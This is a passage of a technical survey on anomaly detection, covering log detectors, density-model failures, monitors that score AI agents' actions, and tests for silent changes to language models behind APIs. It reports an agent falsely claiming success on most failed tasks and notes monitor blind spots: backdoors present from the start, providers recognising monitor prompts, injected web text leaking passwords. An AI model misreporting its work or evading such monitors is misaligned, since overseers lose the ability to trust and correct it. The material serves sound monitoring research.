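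In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They trained six detectors on labelled examples and scored them by average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall. The table gives results for three of the detectors. In the second column, no test session has the same event counts as a training session. In the last column, the test data come from a later period.

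| Detector | HDFS, random split | HDFS, unseen counts | Blue Gene/L, random split | Blue Gene/L, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| LSTM on event order | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Decision trees on the messages' words | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

A random ranking would score about 0.10 on Blue Gene/L. With a random split of HDFS, 99.95% of test sessions had the same event counts as some training session, so a detector could do well by memorizing those counts. Results on sessions with unseen counts vary a lot between splits, so the order of the detectors on those sessions is uncertain. None of the six detectors scores prediction errors, but one that does would be tested on the same repetitive data.

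The share of sequences that are anomalous depends on how a researcher divides the log. Le and Zhang's *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) reports that about 10% of Blue Gene/L's sequences are anomalous if each has 100 lines, about 18% if each covers an hour, and 45% if the researcher groups lines by session. Precision figures are therefore not comparable when the logs were divided differently.

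Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, tested four fast detectors on seven data sets. One detector averages the surprise of a message's words, ignoring their order. The data set mattered more than the detector. Average F1 ranged from 0.28 to 0.88 across data sets, even with thresholds chosen using the labels. In one data set, the log of a supercomputer called Spirit, two thirds of the lines are labelled anomalous, and a detector that looks for rare events cannot find faults that are more common than normal operation.

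### Language models as log detectors

Language models might handle new messages better. DeepLog treats a new message as an unknown symbol, while a language model can treat "connection lost" and "link down" as having much the same meaning. Xiao and colleagues' results give this idea some support, since the detector that used the messages' words did best on the later Blue Gene/L data. However, it did worse than a detector based on event counts in one of four other periods, and it used simple word vectors, not a language model.

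It is still unclear how much modern language models add. *ContraLog* (2026) describes a detector that learns by filling in hidden parts of a log. It again uses HDFS and Blue Gene/L, plus Thunderbird, a log from another supercomputer. A high score on the first two would be weak evidence, because simple rules also do well on them. Xiao and colleagues say LogLLM, a 2024 detector built on a large language model, still needs testing under their stricter conditions.

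Computing time is another obstacle. Nyyssölä and colleagues judge that large language models do not yet scale to large unlabelled logs. Even DeepLog, which needs about a millisecond per entry, would take more than two days to process Thunderbird's 211 million lines on one machine. A faster detector could pick out the strangest lines and pass only those to a language model.

### A queue instead of an alarm

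Ranking does not improve the scores. Reviewing the 250 highest-scoring employee-days finds the same threats as reviewing those flagged by a threshold that selects 250. When threats are rare, most of those 250 will be harmless, for the base-rate reasons given earlier.

A false alarm does less harm when an analyst reviews it than when the monitor acts on it automatically. If Tuor and colleagues' system locked the account of everyone it flagged, it would lock out about 250 employees a day, nearly all of them innocent. An analyst working through a review queue would spend a few minutes on each of those mistakes. The analyst can also use information that the score lacks, such as whether the employee has just changed jobs.

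A queue also keeps the workload steady when normal behaviour changes. At the end of one day in the Los Alamos data, the scores of the strangest 1% of lines rose sharply for hours, for reasons nobody had recorded. A fixed threshold would have produced far more alarms than usual, while a queue would have given the analyst the same number of lines to read. However, the unexplained activity might have pushed real attacks further down the queue.

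The fixed budget also has drawbacks. Analysts review 250 employee-days even when there is no threat, and they miss a threat that ranks 251st. Tuor and colleagues also assume that an analyst will recognise every threat in the queue, which is optimistic when only about one case in a thousand is a threat. The daily ranking is available only after the day ends. That may be soon enough to catch an employee who has been copying files for weeks, but an attack that takes ten minutes needs an automatic response, with a threshold high enough that people will tolerate the interruptions.

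## Why a probable sequence can still be abnormal

An anomaly can be more probable than typical normal data, even though detectors such as DeepLog rely on abnormal events being improbable under a model of normal ones. A monitor that flags only high surprise will then rank the anomaly among the most normal items in the stream.

### House numbers and handwritten digits

The best-known example comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) used Glow, a generative model that learns the distribution of its training images and can calculate the probability density of any new one. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They trained another copy on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested it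 on handwritten digits (MNIST).

The table gives the average surprise per pixel value in bits, which use logarithms to base 2.

| Training images | Surprise on training images | Surprise on new images of the same kind | Surprise on foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the foreign images were less surprising than the training images. The difference was about one bit per value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it adds up to more than 3,000 bits per image.

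Two other kinds of model had the same fault as Glow, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones much as DeepLog predicts the next log entry. Averaging five copies of Glow did not help. The fault ran in only one direction, however, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did assign higher surprise to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Blank images had the lowest surprise, at 0.589 bits for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

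Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by how much the images vary. House-number photographs have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10, but the variance in the three colour channels is 11% to 21% lower. With a Gaussian baseline, it is easy to see why this matters. If the normal data have standard deviation σ, and the foreign data have the same mean but standard deviation s, the average surprise of the foreign data is

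½ · (s/σ)² + constant

Normal data have an average surprise of ½ plus the constant, compared with only ⅛ plus the constant for data with half the spread. The analysis for Glow is approximate and covers only a simplified version of the model, but it correctly predicts that making images greyer lowers their surprise.

A thermometer on the pump that is stuck at one reading would have the same effect. If the model predicts that each reading will equal the last, every error is zero and the surprise is as low as it can be.

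### A coin that never lands tails

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads. Its surprise is −100 · ln 0.7, or about 36 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails has a surprise of

−70 · ln 0.7 − 30 · ln 0.3 ≈ 61 nats

Any particular sequence with 30 tails is about a hundred billion times less probable than 100 heads. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ such sequences and only one with no tails, so the coin almost always produces a sequence with roughly 30 tails. The total surprise has a mean of 61 nats and a standard deviation of 3.9, which puts 100 heads about 6.5 standard deviations below the mean.

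Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect that someone had swapped the coin. But a monitor with a threshold of 69 nats would raise no alarm, and lowering the threshold to 65 would only add false alarms from ordinary sequences.

Images and multichannel telemetry behave the same way because they also combine many uncertain values. With 3,072 Gaussian channels, for example, a typical reading has a Mahalanobis distance from the mean of about 55, the square root of the number of channels. The density is highest at the mean, but readings almost never fall near it.

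### Alarms for low surprise

The obvious remedy is to raise an alarm when surprise is either unusually low or unusually high. For the coin, a two-sided test might accept any sequence with a surprise between 53 and 69 nats. This range covers sequences with 21 to 39 tails, which the coin produces about 96% of the time, and excludes 100 heads.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for groups of images. A group is "typical" if its average surprise is close to the average for normal data. With M images whose surprises are s₁ to s_M, the alarm sounds when

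|(s₁ + … + s_M)/M − H| > ε

Here H is the average surprise on the training images. The threshold ε is the 99th percentile of deviations from H among groups of M normal images drawn repeatedly from held-out data. The table gives the share of foreign groups that the test flagged. The test also flagged 1% to 5% of normal groups.

| Model and training images | Foreign images | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 25 |
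|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters in many fonts | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test works well on the original puzzle when given about ten foreign images at once. This makes it useful for detecting a lasting change in a data source, but less useful for finding one bad item among many good ones.

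Larger groups cannot fix the failure in the last row, because PixelCNN's surprise scores had almost the same distribution on the letters as on the clothing. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces had the same problem with CIFAR-10.

Total surprise can also miss abnormal sequences from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. For example, 70 heads followed by 30 tails has a total surprise of 61 nats, exactly the average for 100 tosses, though nobody would believe the tosses were independent. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test on the surprise of each toss would catch the long run of tails, but it would miss a strictly repeating pattern of seven heads and three tails. To find that pattern, someone would have to think of testing for repetition.

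### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest that the surprise of an image depends too much on its background. Pictures of digits are mostly black, and black pixels are easy to predict. In their tests, an image's share of black pixels correlated at 0.85 with its log-likelihood, which is surprise with the sign reversed.

Their remedy is to train a second model that learns only the background. It has the same design as the main one, but before training, the researchers replace a random share of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%, with other values. This destroys the shapes of shirts and shoes but leaves most of the black. The score for an image x is

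score = ln p(x) − ln p₀(x)

where p is the main model's probability and p₀ the background model's. Both models predict black pixels well, so those pixels nearly cancel. A low score suggests a foreign image, because the main model's knowledge of clothing gave it no advantage.

Ren and colleagues also tested the method on DNA. They trained an LSTM to predict the next letter in fragments from ten classes of bacteria, and checked whether it could recognise fragments from classes that scientists discovered later. The background here is the share of the letters G and C, which varies greatly between bacteria and strongly affects surprise, whether or not the bacterium is new.

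| Normal data | Foreign data | AUROC, surprise | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The gain on images is very large, but the result is only moderate on the DNA test, which is closer to real monitoring. A threshold that caught 80% of the new fragments would also flag 47% of the known ones, compared with 66% when using surprise alone.

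The background model also has to be chosen carefully. Ren and colleagues tuned theirs on foreign data of a different kind from the test data. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compares several ways of altering the training images for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. At normal brightness, three of them gave an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.95, while random perturbations gave 0.05. One of those three fell to 0.31 when the house numbers were 80% brighter.

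The ratio works when the background model resembles the anomaly, so somebody has to guess what the anomaly will look like. In the coin example, if the background model is a fair coin, 100 heads scores about +34 and a typical sequence +8, so 100 heads looks more normal than the typical sequence. If the background model is a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, 100 heads scores −35 and a typical sequence +78, which makes the anomaly obvious.

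### When the density model is perfect

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a better model would not remove the need for such guesses, because density depends on how someone chose to record the data.

Suppose a server's response times are spread evenly between 1 and 10 seconds. The density is 1/9 everywhere, so no response time is more anomalous than another. Now suppose the engineer records the same data as a speed, r = 1/time, in responses per second. The density of r is

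p(r) = (1/9) / r²

which is 11.1 for a ten-second response and 0.11 for a one-second response. The fastest responses now have a hundredth of the density of the slowest, so a monitor would flag them first. Both densities are exactly right, and each record can be converted into the other without losing anything.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, for any ranking of the data from normal to strange, there is a reversible way to re-encode the data so that a perfect density model produces that ranking. There is also an encoding in which every point has the same density. A typicality test accepts every point in that encoding, so it cannot detect anomalies there either.

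The argument depends on a disputable principle that, with unlimited data, a reversible change of encoding should not alter a detector's verdict. An engineer might reply that nobody uses strange encodings for temperature, and that degrees are a sensible scale because equal steps affect the pump about equally. That is a good reason to use degrees, but it relies on knowledge of pumps that the density model does not contain. The defence is weaker for photographs, since camera makers did not choose pixel values with anomaly detection in mind.

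Re-encoding the data does not change a likelihood ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio still depends on the choice of background model.

The proof covers continuous data, and relabelling the events in a log does not change their probabilities. But someone must still decide which events count as the same. In the earlier example from DeepLog, "Deleting instance files" had a probability of 0.70 and a surprise of 0.36. If the log recorded ten equally likely versions of that message, one for each disk, each would have a probability of 0.07 and a surprise of 2.66, even though the machine was behaving the same way. The same choice arises with AI agents, where a monitor could record a tool call as "read a file" or include the file's full name.

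### Grading an agent's tool calls

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text, so it can score an agent's actions without special training. These probabilities can also show that a provider has changed its model, but the aim here is to find individual wrong actions.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, studied agents whose providers hide the model's own probabilities. A smaller open model reads the same context as the agent, along with the action the agent proposes, and scores that action. The researchers compared four signals:

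- Teacher forcing is the log-probability of the values in the call, such as a date or an amount.
- Request-PMI is that log-probability minus the log-probability of the same values when the scorer cannot see the user's request.
- The verdict is the probability of "yes" when the scorer has to answer whether the action is correct.
- Tool-choice competition checks whether the scorer prefers the agent's tool to similar ones.

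The table gives AUROCs for separating correct actions from wrong ones, with the agent's stated confidence for comparison. A dash means the researchers could not apply the signal or did not report it.

| Test | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Request-PMI | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding tasks in apps | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| Tool use over several turns | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
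| Short structured calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| Nested calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| Calls with a required value withheld | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |

The verdict worked best when the whole action was wrong, while teacher forcing was better at finding wrong values in nested calls. When the likely error was choosing the wrong tool, tool-choice competition scored 0.681 and the verdict scored 0.592.

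Teacher forcing can also make an error look more normal than the correct action, because a generic wrong value may be more probable than a correct but unusual one. Suppose a customer asks for a refund in Danish kroner and the agent enters US dollars. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Currency in the call | Probability with the request | Probability without it | Surprise with the request | Request-PMI |
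|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.59 |
| Danish kroner (right) | 0.30 | 0.001 | 1.20 | 5.70 |

The wrong call is less surprising than the right one. Request-PMI corrects this because it is a likelihood ratio. It compares the call's probability given the request with the probability the scorer assigns without the request, which serves as the background model. This may be why it did so much better than teacher forcing on short calls. It did worse on nested calls, perhaps because many of their values come from the output of earlier calls instead of the request.

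Zhao and colleagues therefore use labelled examples to determine whether a high probability is a good or a bad sign for each kind of task, and they warn that this direction does not carry over to other tasks. Needing labels is a serious drawback for a method whose main attraction was that it required no examples of failure. Once the directions were set, combining the verdict and teacher-forcing signals was the safest choice when the type of error was unknown. The combination's AUROC was never more than 0.019 below that of the best available signal, while either signal alone could fall short by 0.17 or more.

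They also showed the combined score to the agent after each step. On a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 40% to 52%, and random numbers in place of the score had no clear effect. On a set of app tasks, it rose from 60% to 73%, but random numbers did just as well, so this increase isn't evidence that the score helped. Errors in the app tasks usually produced an error message, so the agent already had the information it needed.

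### Token surprise compared with behaviour

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) found that token log-probabilities were of little use for monitoring agents that operate a desktop computer. It tested two agents on 361 tasks. The stronger agent failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those, so its own reports were not a reliable way to detect failure either.

The weaker agent was an open model with 7 billion parameters, so the researchers had full access to its token probabilities. They tested whether these could separate the agent's false claims of success from its true ones. The best probability-based signal reached an AUROC of 0.687, and several signals based only on the agent's behaviour did better. For the stronger agent, log-probabilities did not help predict failure once run length was taken into account. At least one other agent monitor no longer uses token surprise.

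The next table shows how well some behavioural signals predicted the stronger agent's failures.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total tokens written | 0.802 |
| Highest surprise of any step's timing, screen change and amount of text | 0.788 |
| Frequency of phrases such as "different approach" or "going in circles" | 0.760 |
| Largest error in predicting the next screen | 0.741 |
| Number of steps | 0.702 |

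Two of these are novelty scores of the kind used on machines, fitted only to successful runs. So surprise can be useful for monitoring an agent if the monitor measures what the agent does instead of how predictable its words are. Some of the effect is probably due to length, though, because failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, and a run with more scores tends to have a higher maximum. A combination of eight signals reached 0.828, which was not significantly better than counting tokens.

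The combined monitor was more useful while the agent was still working. Kumar and colleagues used a CUSUM over six signals and set its threshold on successful runs to keep the false-alarm rate below 10%. It caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and flagged 6.6% of successful runs. In a test using successful runs held out of the fitting, it caught 41% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate, compared with 34% for a CUSUM on tokens alone. About 61% of the combined monitor's alarms were correct when 20% of runs failed. If only 1% of runs failed, about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

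One of the monitor's six signals raises the risk score when new screens stop appearing, because an agent that keeps returning to the same screens is often stuck. The weaker agent failed mainly in this way, sometimes repeating identical reasoning from one step to the next. Language models predict repeated text easily, so token surprise would probably be low in such a loop, as it is for the coin that always lands heads.

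The monitor was weakest on failures that looked like ordinary work. It caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, but only two of nine in the web browser and none of the three in documents. In one document task, the agent based its plan on wrong assumptions about the required style, then carried it out without error. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

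## Detecting that a language model behind an API has changed

Most companies that use a language model reach it through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. They cannot inspect the model, and its provider can alter it without telling them. The provider might train it further, compress it to save money, send some requests to a cheaper model, or rewrite the system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation).

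*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine gave their models dated or versioned names, but none let outsiders check whether the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. A provider can also change the model without changing its name, as DeepSeek did when it served ten releases as "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months.

### Tracking the first token

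*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that repeatedly sends a model the letter "x" and requests one token of output. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities ("logprobs") of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The monitor compares these predictions with the model's earlier ones, so there is no prediction error to score.

Identical requests to an unchanged model can return different log-probabilities, so a check for equality is not enough to detect a change. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different results. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the same prompt fluctuated around a stable average.

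Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages from two periods:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here, a is a token's average log-probability in the first period, b is its average in the second, and n is the number of different tokens returned. If a response omits a token, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability in that response.

A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than chance would produce. It pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the original S.

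Suppose a token's log-probability is −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02 in three early responses and −1.04, −1.05 and −1.06 in three later ones. Six values can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only two of those put the three highest values in one group, so the p-value is 0.10. With ten responses on each side and no overlap in their values, it would be about 0.00001. The test does not require the fluctuations to be Gaussian, but it assumes that the responses are interchangeable when the model has not changed. A daily cycle in server load could violate that assumption.

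### 290 altered models

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They trained some versions further, added random noise to others, and deleted some of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the rest. They compared logprob tracking with two alternatives.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
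| Logprob tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | The text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two AUROCs overlap substantially, so the advantage in cost is much clearer than the advantage in accuracy. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one sample an hour. A test needs ten samples from after a change, which take ten hours to collect at that rate.

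Logprob tracking was the best method for detecting very small changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 when only about 0.1% of the weights were missing, while the algebra questions reached that score at about 6% and MET at half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on one conversation.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) was hard for all three methods to detect. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers that adjust them. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. The weakness matters because LoRA is a common way to customise a model and takes little compute. But the benchmark may exaggerate it, because it used the same learning rate for both kinds of training, and engineers usually choose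 a higher one for LoRA.

### 189 live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They did not use the permutation test to decide which changes to report, because at a 5% significance level, hourly tests over the 42.8 endpoint-years they observed would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms.

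Instead, they compared adjacent windows of 24 samples and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, whose users might have expected more stability. The rule found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

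An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The live monitor was therefore far less sensitive than the benchmark suggests and would probably have missed a single step of fine-tuning. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody has a record of the real changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

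### Methods that need only text

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that uses only the output token.

One way to detect a change is to query the model with its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses among tokens, set to zero. The model then always picks the most likely token, so for most prompts the answer never varies and a small change in the model has no visible effect. The exceptions are "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied. Rounding differences break the tie, so the answer varies from one request to the next. After even a slight change to the model, one token usually becomes clearly more likely than the others and the answer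 stops varying.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent each endpoint up to 2,000 very short prompts, three times each, and kept the prompts that did not get the same answer every time. They found at least one border input on 102 of 131 endpoints. The monitor records 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, then collects three new answers to each at every check.

With only three answers per input, two exactly tied tokens will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, even if the model has not changed. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever one of the usual answers was missing would therefore give a false alarm in about 76% of checks on five such inputs. Chauvin and colleagues instead measure the distance between the new answers' frequencies and the reference frequencies, and average it over the five inputs.

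On a new set of altered models, this method had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year, while MET had an AUROC of 0.61 at the same cost. The $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour. At ten requests an hour, the logprob method would cost about $1.40 a year instead of $0.14, which is closer to the price of this method.

The researchers then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. They counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days, which reduces false alarms but delays the warning. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

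In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary writing instead. They had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as length, vocabulary and sentiment. They compared each feature using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it usually detected a difference of 3 percentage points in the share written by a newer model, but never one of 2 points. The newer model's texts were about 2.7 times as long as the older one's, so a replacement that wrote at the same length would be harder to detect this way.

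The method also detected hidden instructions. Dima and colleagues added a line to a system prompt telling the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. A line about being the "brightest and happiest" also lowered it, to 0.48, so the direction of a shift does not always indicate its cause.

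### Honest providers differ too

Two providers can honestly offer the same open model and still return different text because they use different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. A monitor can detect even small differences in these settings. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 triggered an alert after 18 hourly checks.

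Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate such choices from fraud, in which a provider answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and scores each response from the API:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here s is the surprise of each token, H is the surprise expected at that point, and σ² is its variance. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, which removes most differences that affect every response. A cheaper model's responses should still stand out, so the auditor counts responses with z above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the highest of their 95th percentiles.

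An audit of 200 responses had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. When the main substitute model answered 10% of requests, the audit detected it in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and settings. It almost never detected one deployment of the advertised model's previous release when the answers were long.

The audit's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the range of configurations it covers. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of that range, the rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27% in one setting. Even with the full range, the audit flagged an endpoint with a documented extra system prompt 79% to 99% of the time. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the customer thought they were buying.

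### Checking continuously

Frequent checks need a different guarantee from a single test. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, provide one by treating each new observation as a bet. Before the observation arrives, the monitor uses past data to choose a function f that should be higher if the data have changed. The return r is the value of f for the new observation minus its average on a calibration set of normal data. The monitor adds one unit of imaginary money at every step, and its wealth is

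M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) · (1 + λ · r(t)), starting from M(0) = 0

where λ sets the size of the bet. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α.

In one of their tests, the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. Suppose f is 1 for a review that mentions it and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. Each review that mentions ambiance multiplies the wealth by 1.24, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.74. Before the change, gains and losses cancel on average. Afterwards, the wealth grows by about 17% per review in the long run.

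The guarantee holds because the bets are fair. On unchanged data, the expected wealth equals the number of units added. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1,000, the monitor must have added at least 1,000 units on average by then. It adds one unit per observation, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. This is true even if the monitor keeps changing f, provided it chooses f before each observation. CUSUM tables give a similar average, but they assume a particular distribution for the scores.

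The proof assumes independent observations and is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large, though 30 examples were enough in the researchers' tests. The guarantee covers the average time before a false alarm, so some false alarms will come much sooner.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on AI-drafted clinical notes and doctors' edits to them, collected at a San Francisco hospital group before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to bet on detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed measure. But a change in the doctors' editing habits could also have raised an alarm. Isolating changes in the model would require a different method that uses fixed prompts.

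### Whether the change matters

The monitor's alarm after the hospital's update was correct, but the change was welcome. Doctors had to restructure drafts or remove unnecessary material less often, and many said the notes had improved. One of the 37 changes in the logprob study was probably trivial, since the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because such changes can make research impossible to reproduce. Scientists therefore have good reason to want a very sensitive test. But a company worried about safety needs to know what changed, and S cannot identify that. A harmless hardware upgrade may shift every log-probability a little, while a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase may barely affect the answer to "x". The researchers sensibly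 propose using their test as a cheap first check that prompts a fuller investigation.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, a 2024 paper, describes a test that sends the same prompts to an old and a new model, scores the responses for a chosen behaviour, and bets that the difference is larger than a set tolerance. The test ignores unimportant changes, but somebody has to choose the behaviour in advance. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar distinction for regulation, in which a large change in capability or in what a model refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation, while smaller drift would require only updated documentation. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative.

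A provider could also evade the monitor by recognising the monitor's prompts and answering them with the old model. Less obviously, a company may serve different versions in its API and its chatbot. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times, but a monitor of xAI's API might have found nothing unusual.

A model can behave badly even if its provider is honest and hasn't changed it. The test won't detect a backdoor that was there from the start, because the backdoor is part of the baseline, like the pump's leak. It will also find nothing if a user persuades the model to help with a crime, or if text on a malicious web page causes it to leak a password. The model's weights and its answer to "x" stay the same in these cases, so a monitor would have to examine what the model does in that run.

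## A prediction-error monitor for AI agents

Dubey's monitor checks each step of an AI agent's run as it happens, using a method much like the one Malhotra and colleagues applied to an engine. A recurrent network trained only on healthy runs predicts each step's readings from the earlier steps. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction errors stay large.

The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge every step, which Dubey says costs more than running the agent. The monitor takes about 200 microseconds per step, roughly a thousandth of the time a judge takes.

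### From a step to an alarm

In one step, an agent might write "I will look for unpaid invoices" and then search a database. Dubey converts each step into three groups of numbers, or channels. The text channel represents what the agent wrote as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. The uncertainty channel summarises how improbable the agent's tokens were under the model that produced them. The action channel describes the tool call. Dubey also records the length of the output and whether a tool returned an error, but not the time each step took, because that depends on the machine.

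The forecasts come from an echo state network, a design that Jaeger introduced in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (2001). An LSTM learns all its weights from data. An echo state network has a large recurrent part, the reservoir, whose weights are random and never change. In its standard form, the reservoir combines each new set of readings with its own previous state:

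r(t) = tanh(W·r(t−1) + V·x(t))

Here x(t) is the list of readings at step t, r(t) is the state of the reservoir, W and V are the fixed random weights, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. Because r(t) depends on r(t−1), the reservoir retains a fading trace of earlier steps. The forecast for the next step is a weighted sum of the reservoir's values:

x̂(t+1) = U·r(t)

Training fits only U. This is a linear problem with a single solution, as Jaeger explains in *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks*, so a computer can solve it quickly. Dubey uses several of these networks, so the monitor depends less on one random draw of weights.

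When the next step arrives, the monitor compares it with the forecast. In outline, each channel's score is

s(t) = average of ((xᵢ(t) − x̂ᵢ(t)) / σᵢ)²

over the readings in that channel, where σᵢ is the usual size of the error on healthy runs. A typical healthy step therefore scores about 1. Each channel has its own CUSUM, which adds up these scores after subtracting the allowance k at each step. The alarm sounds when the largest of the channels' totals reaches the threshold h, and the channel responsible gives the operator a first clue to the cause. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, Dubey sets h so that about one healthy run in twenty exceeds it.

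Suppose an agent has to add up a customer's unpaid invoices, and the invoice tool stops working at the fifth step. The agent keeps calling it. To keep the example short, the action channel has only two readings, which are whether the tool returned an error (1 or 0) and how many arguments the call contained. At step 5, the network forecasts 0.1 and 1.4, but the readings are 1 and 2. If the usual errors are 0.35 and 0.55, the score is

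½ · [((1 − 0.1) / 0.35)² + ((2 − 1.4) / 0.55)²] = ½ · (6.6 + 1.2) = 3.9

The table shows the whole run with k = 1.5 and h = 5. The numbers are made up, and the uncertainty channel stays at zero throughout.

| Step | Text score | Text total | Action score | Action total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
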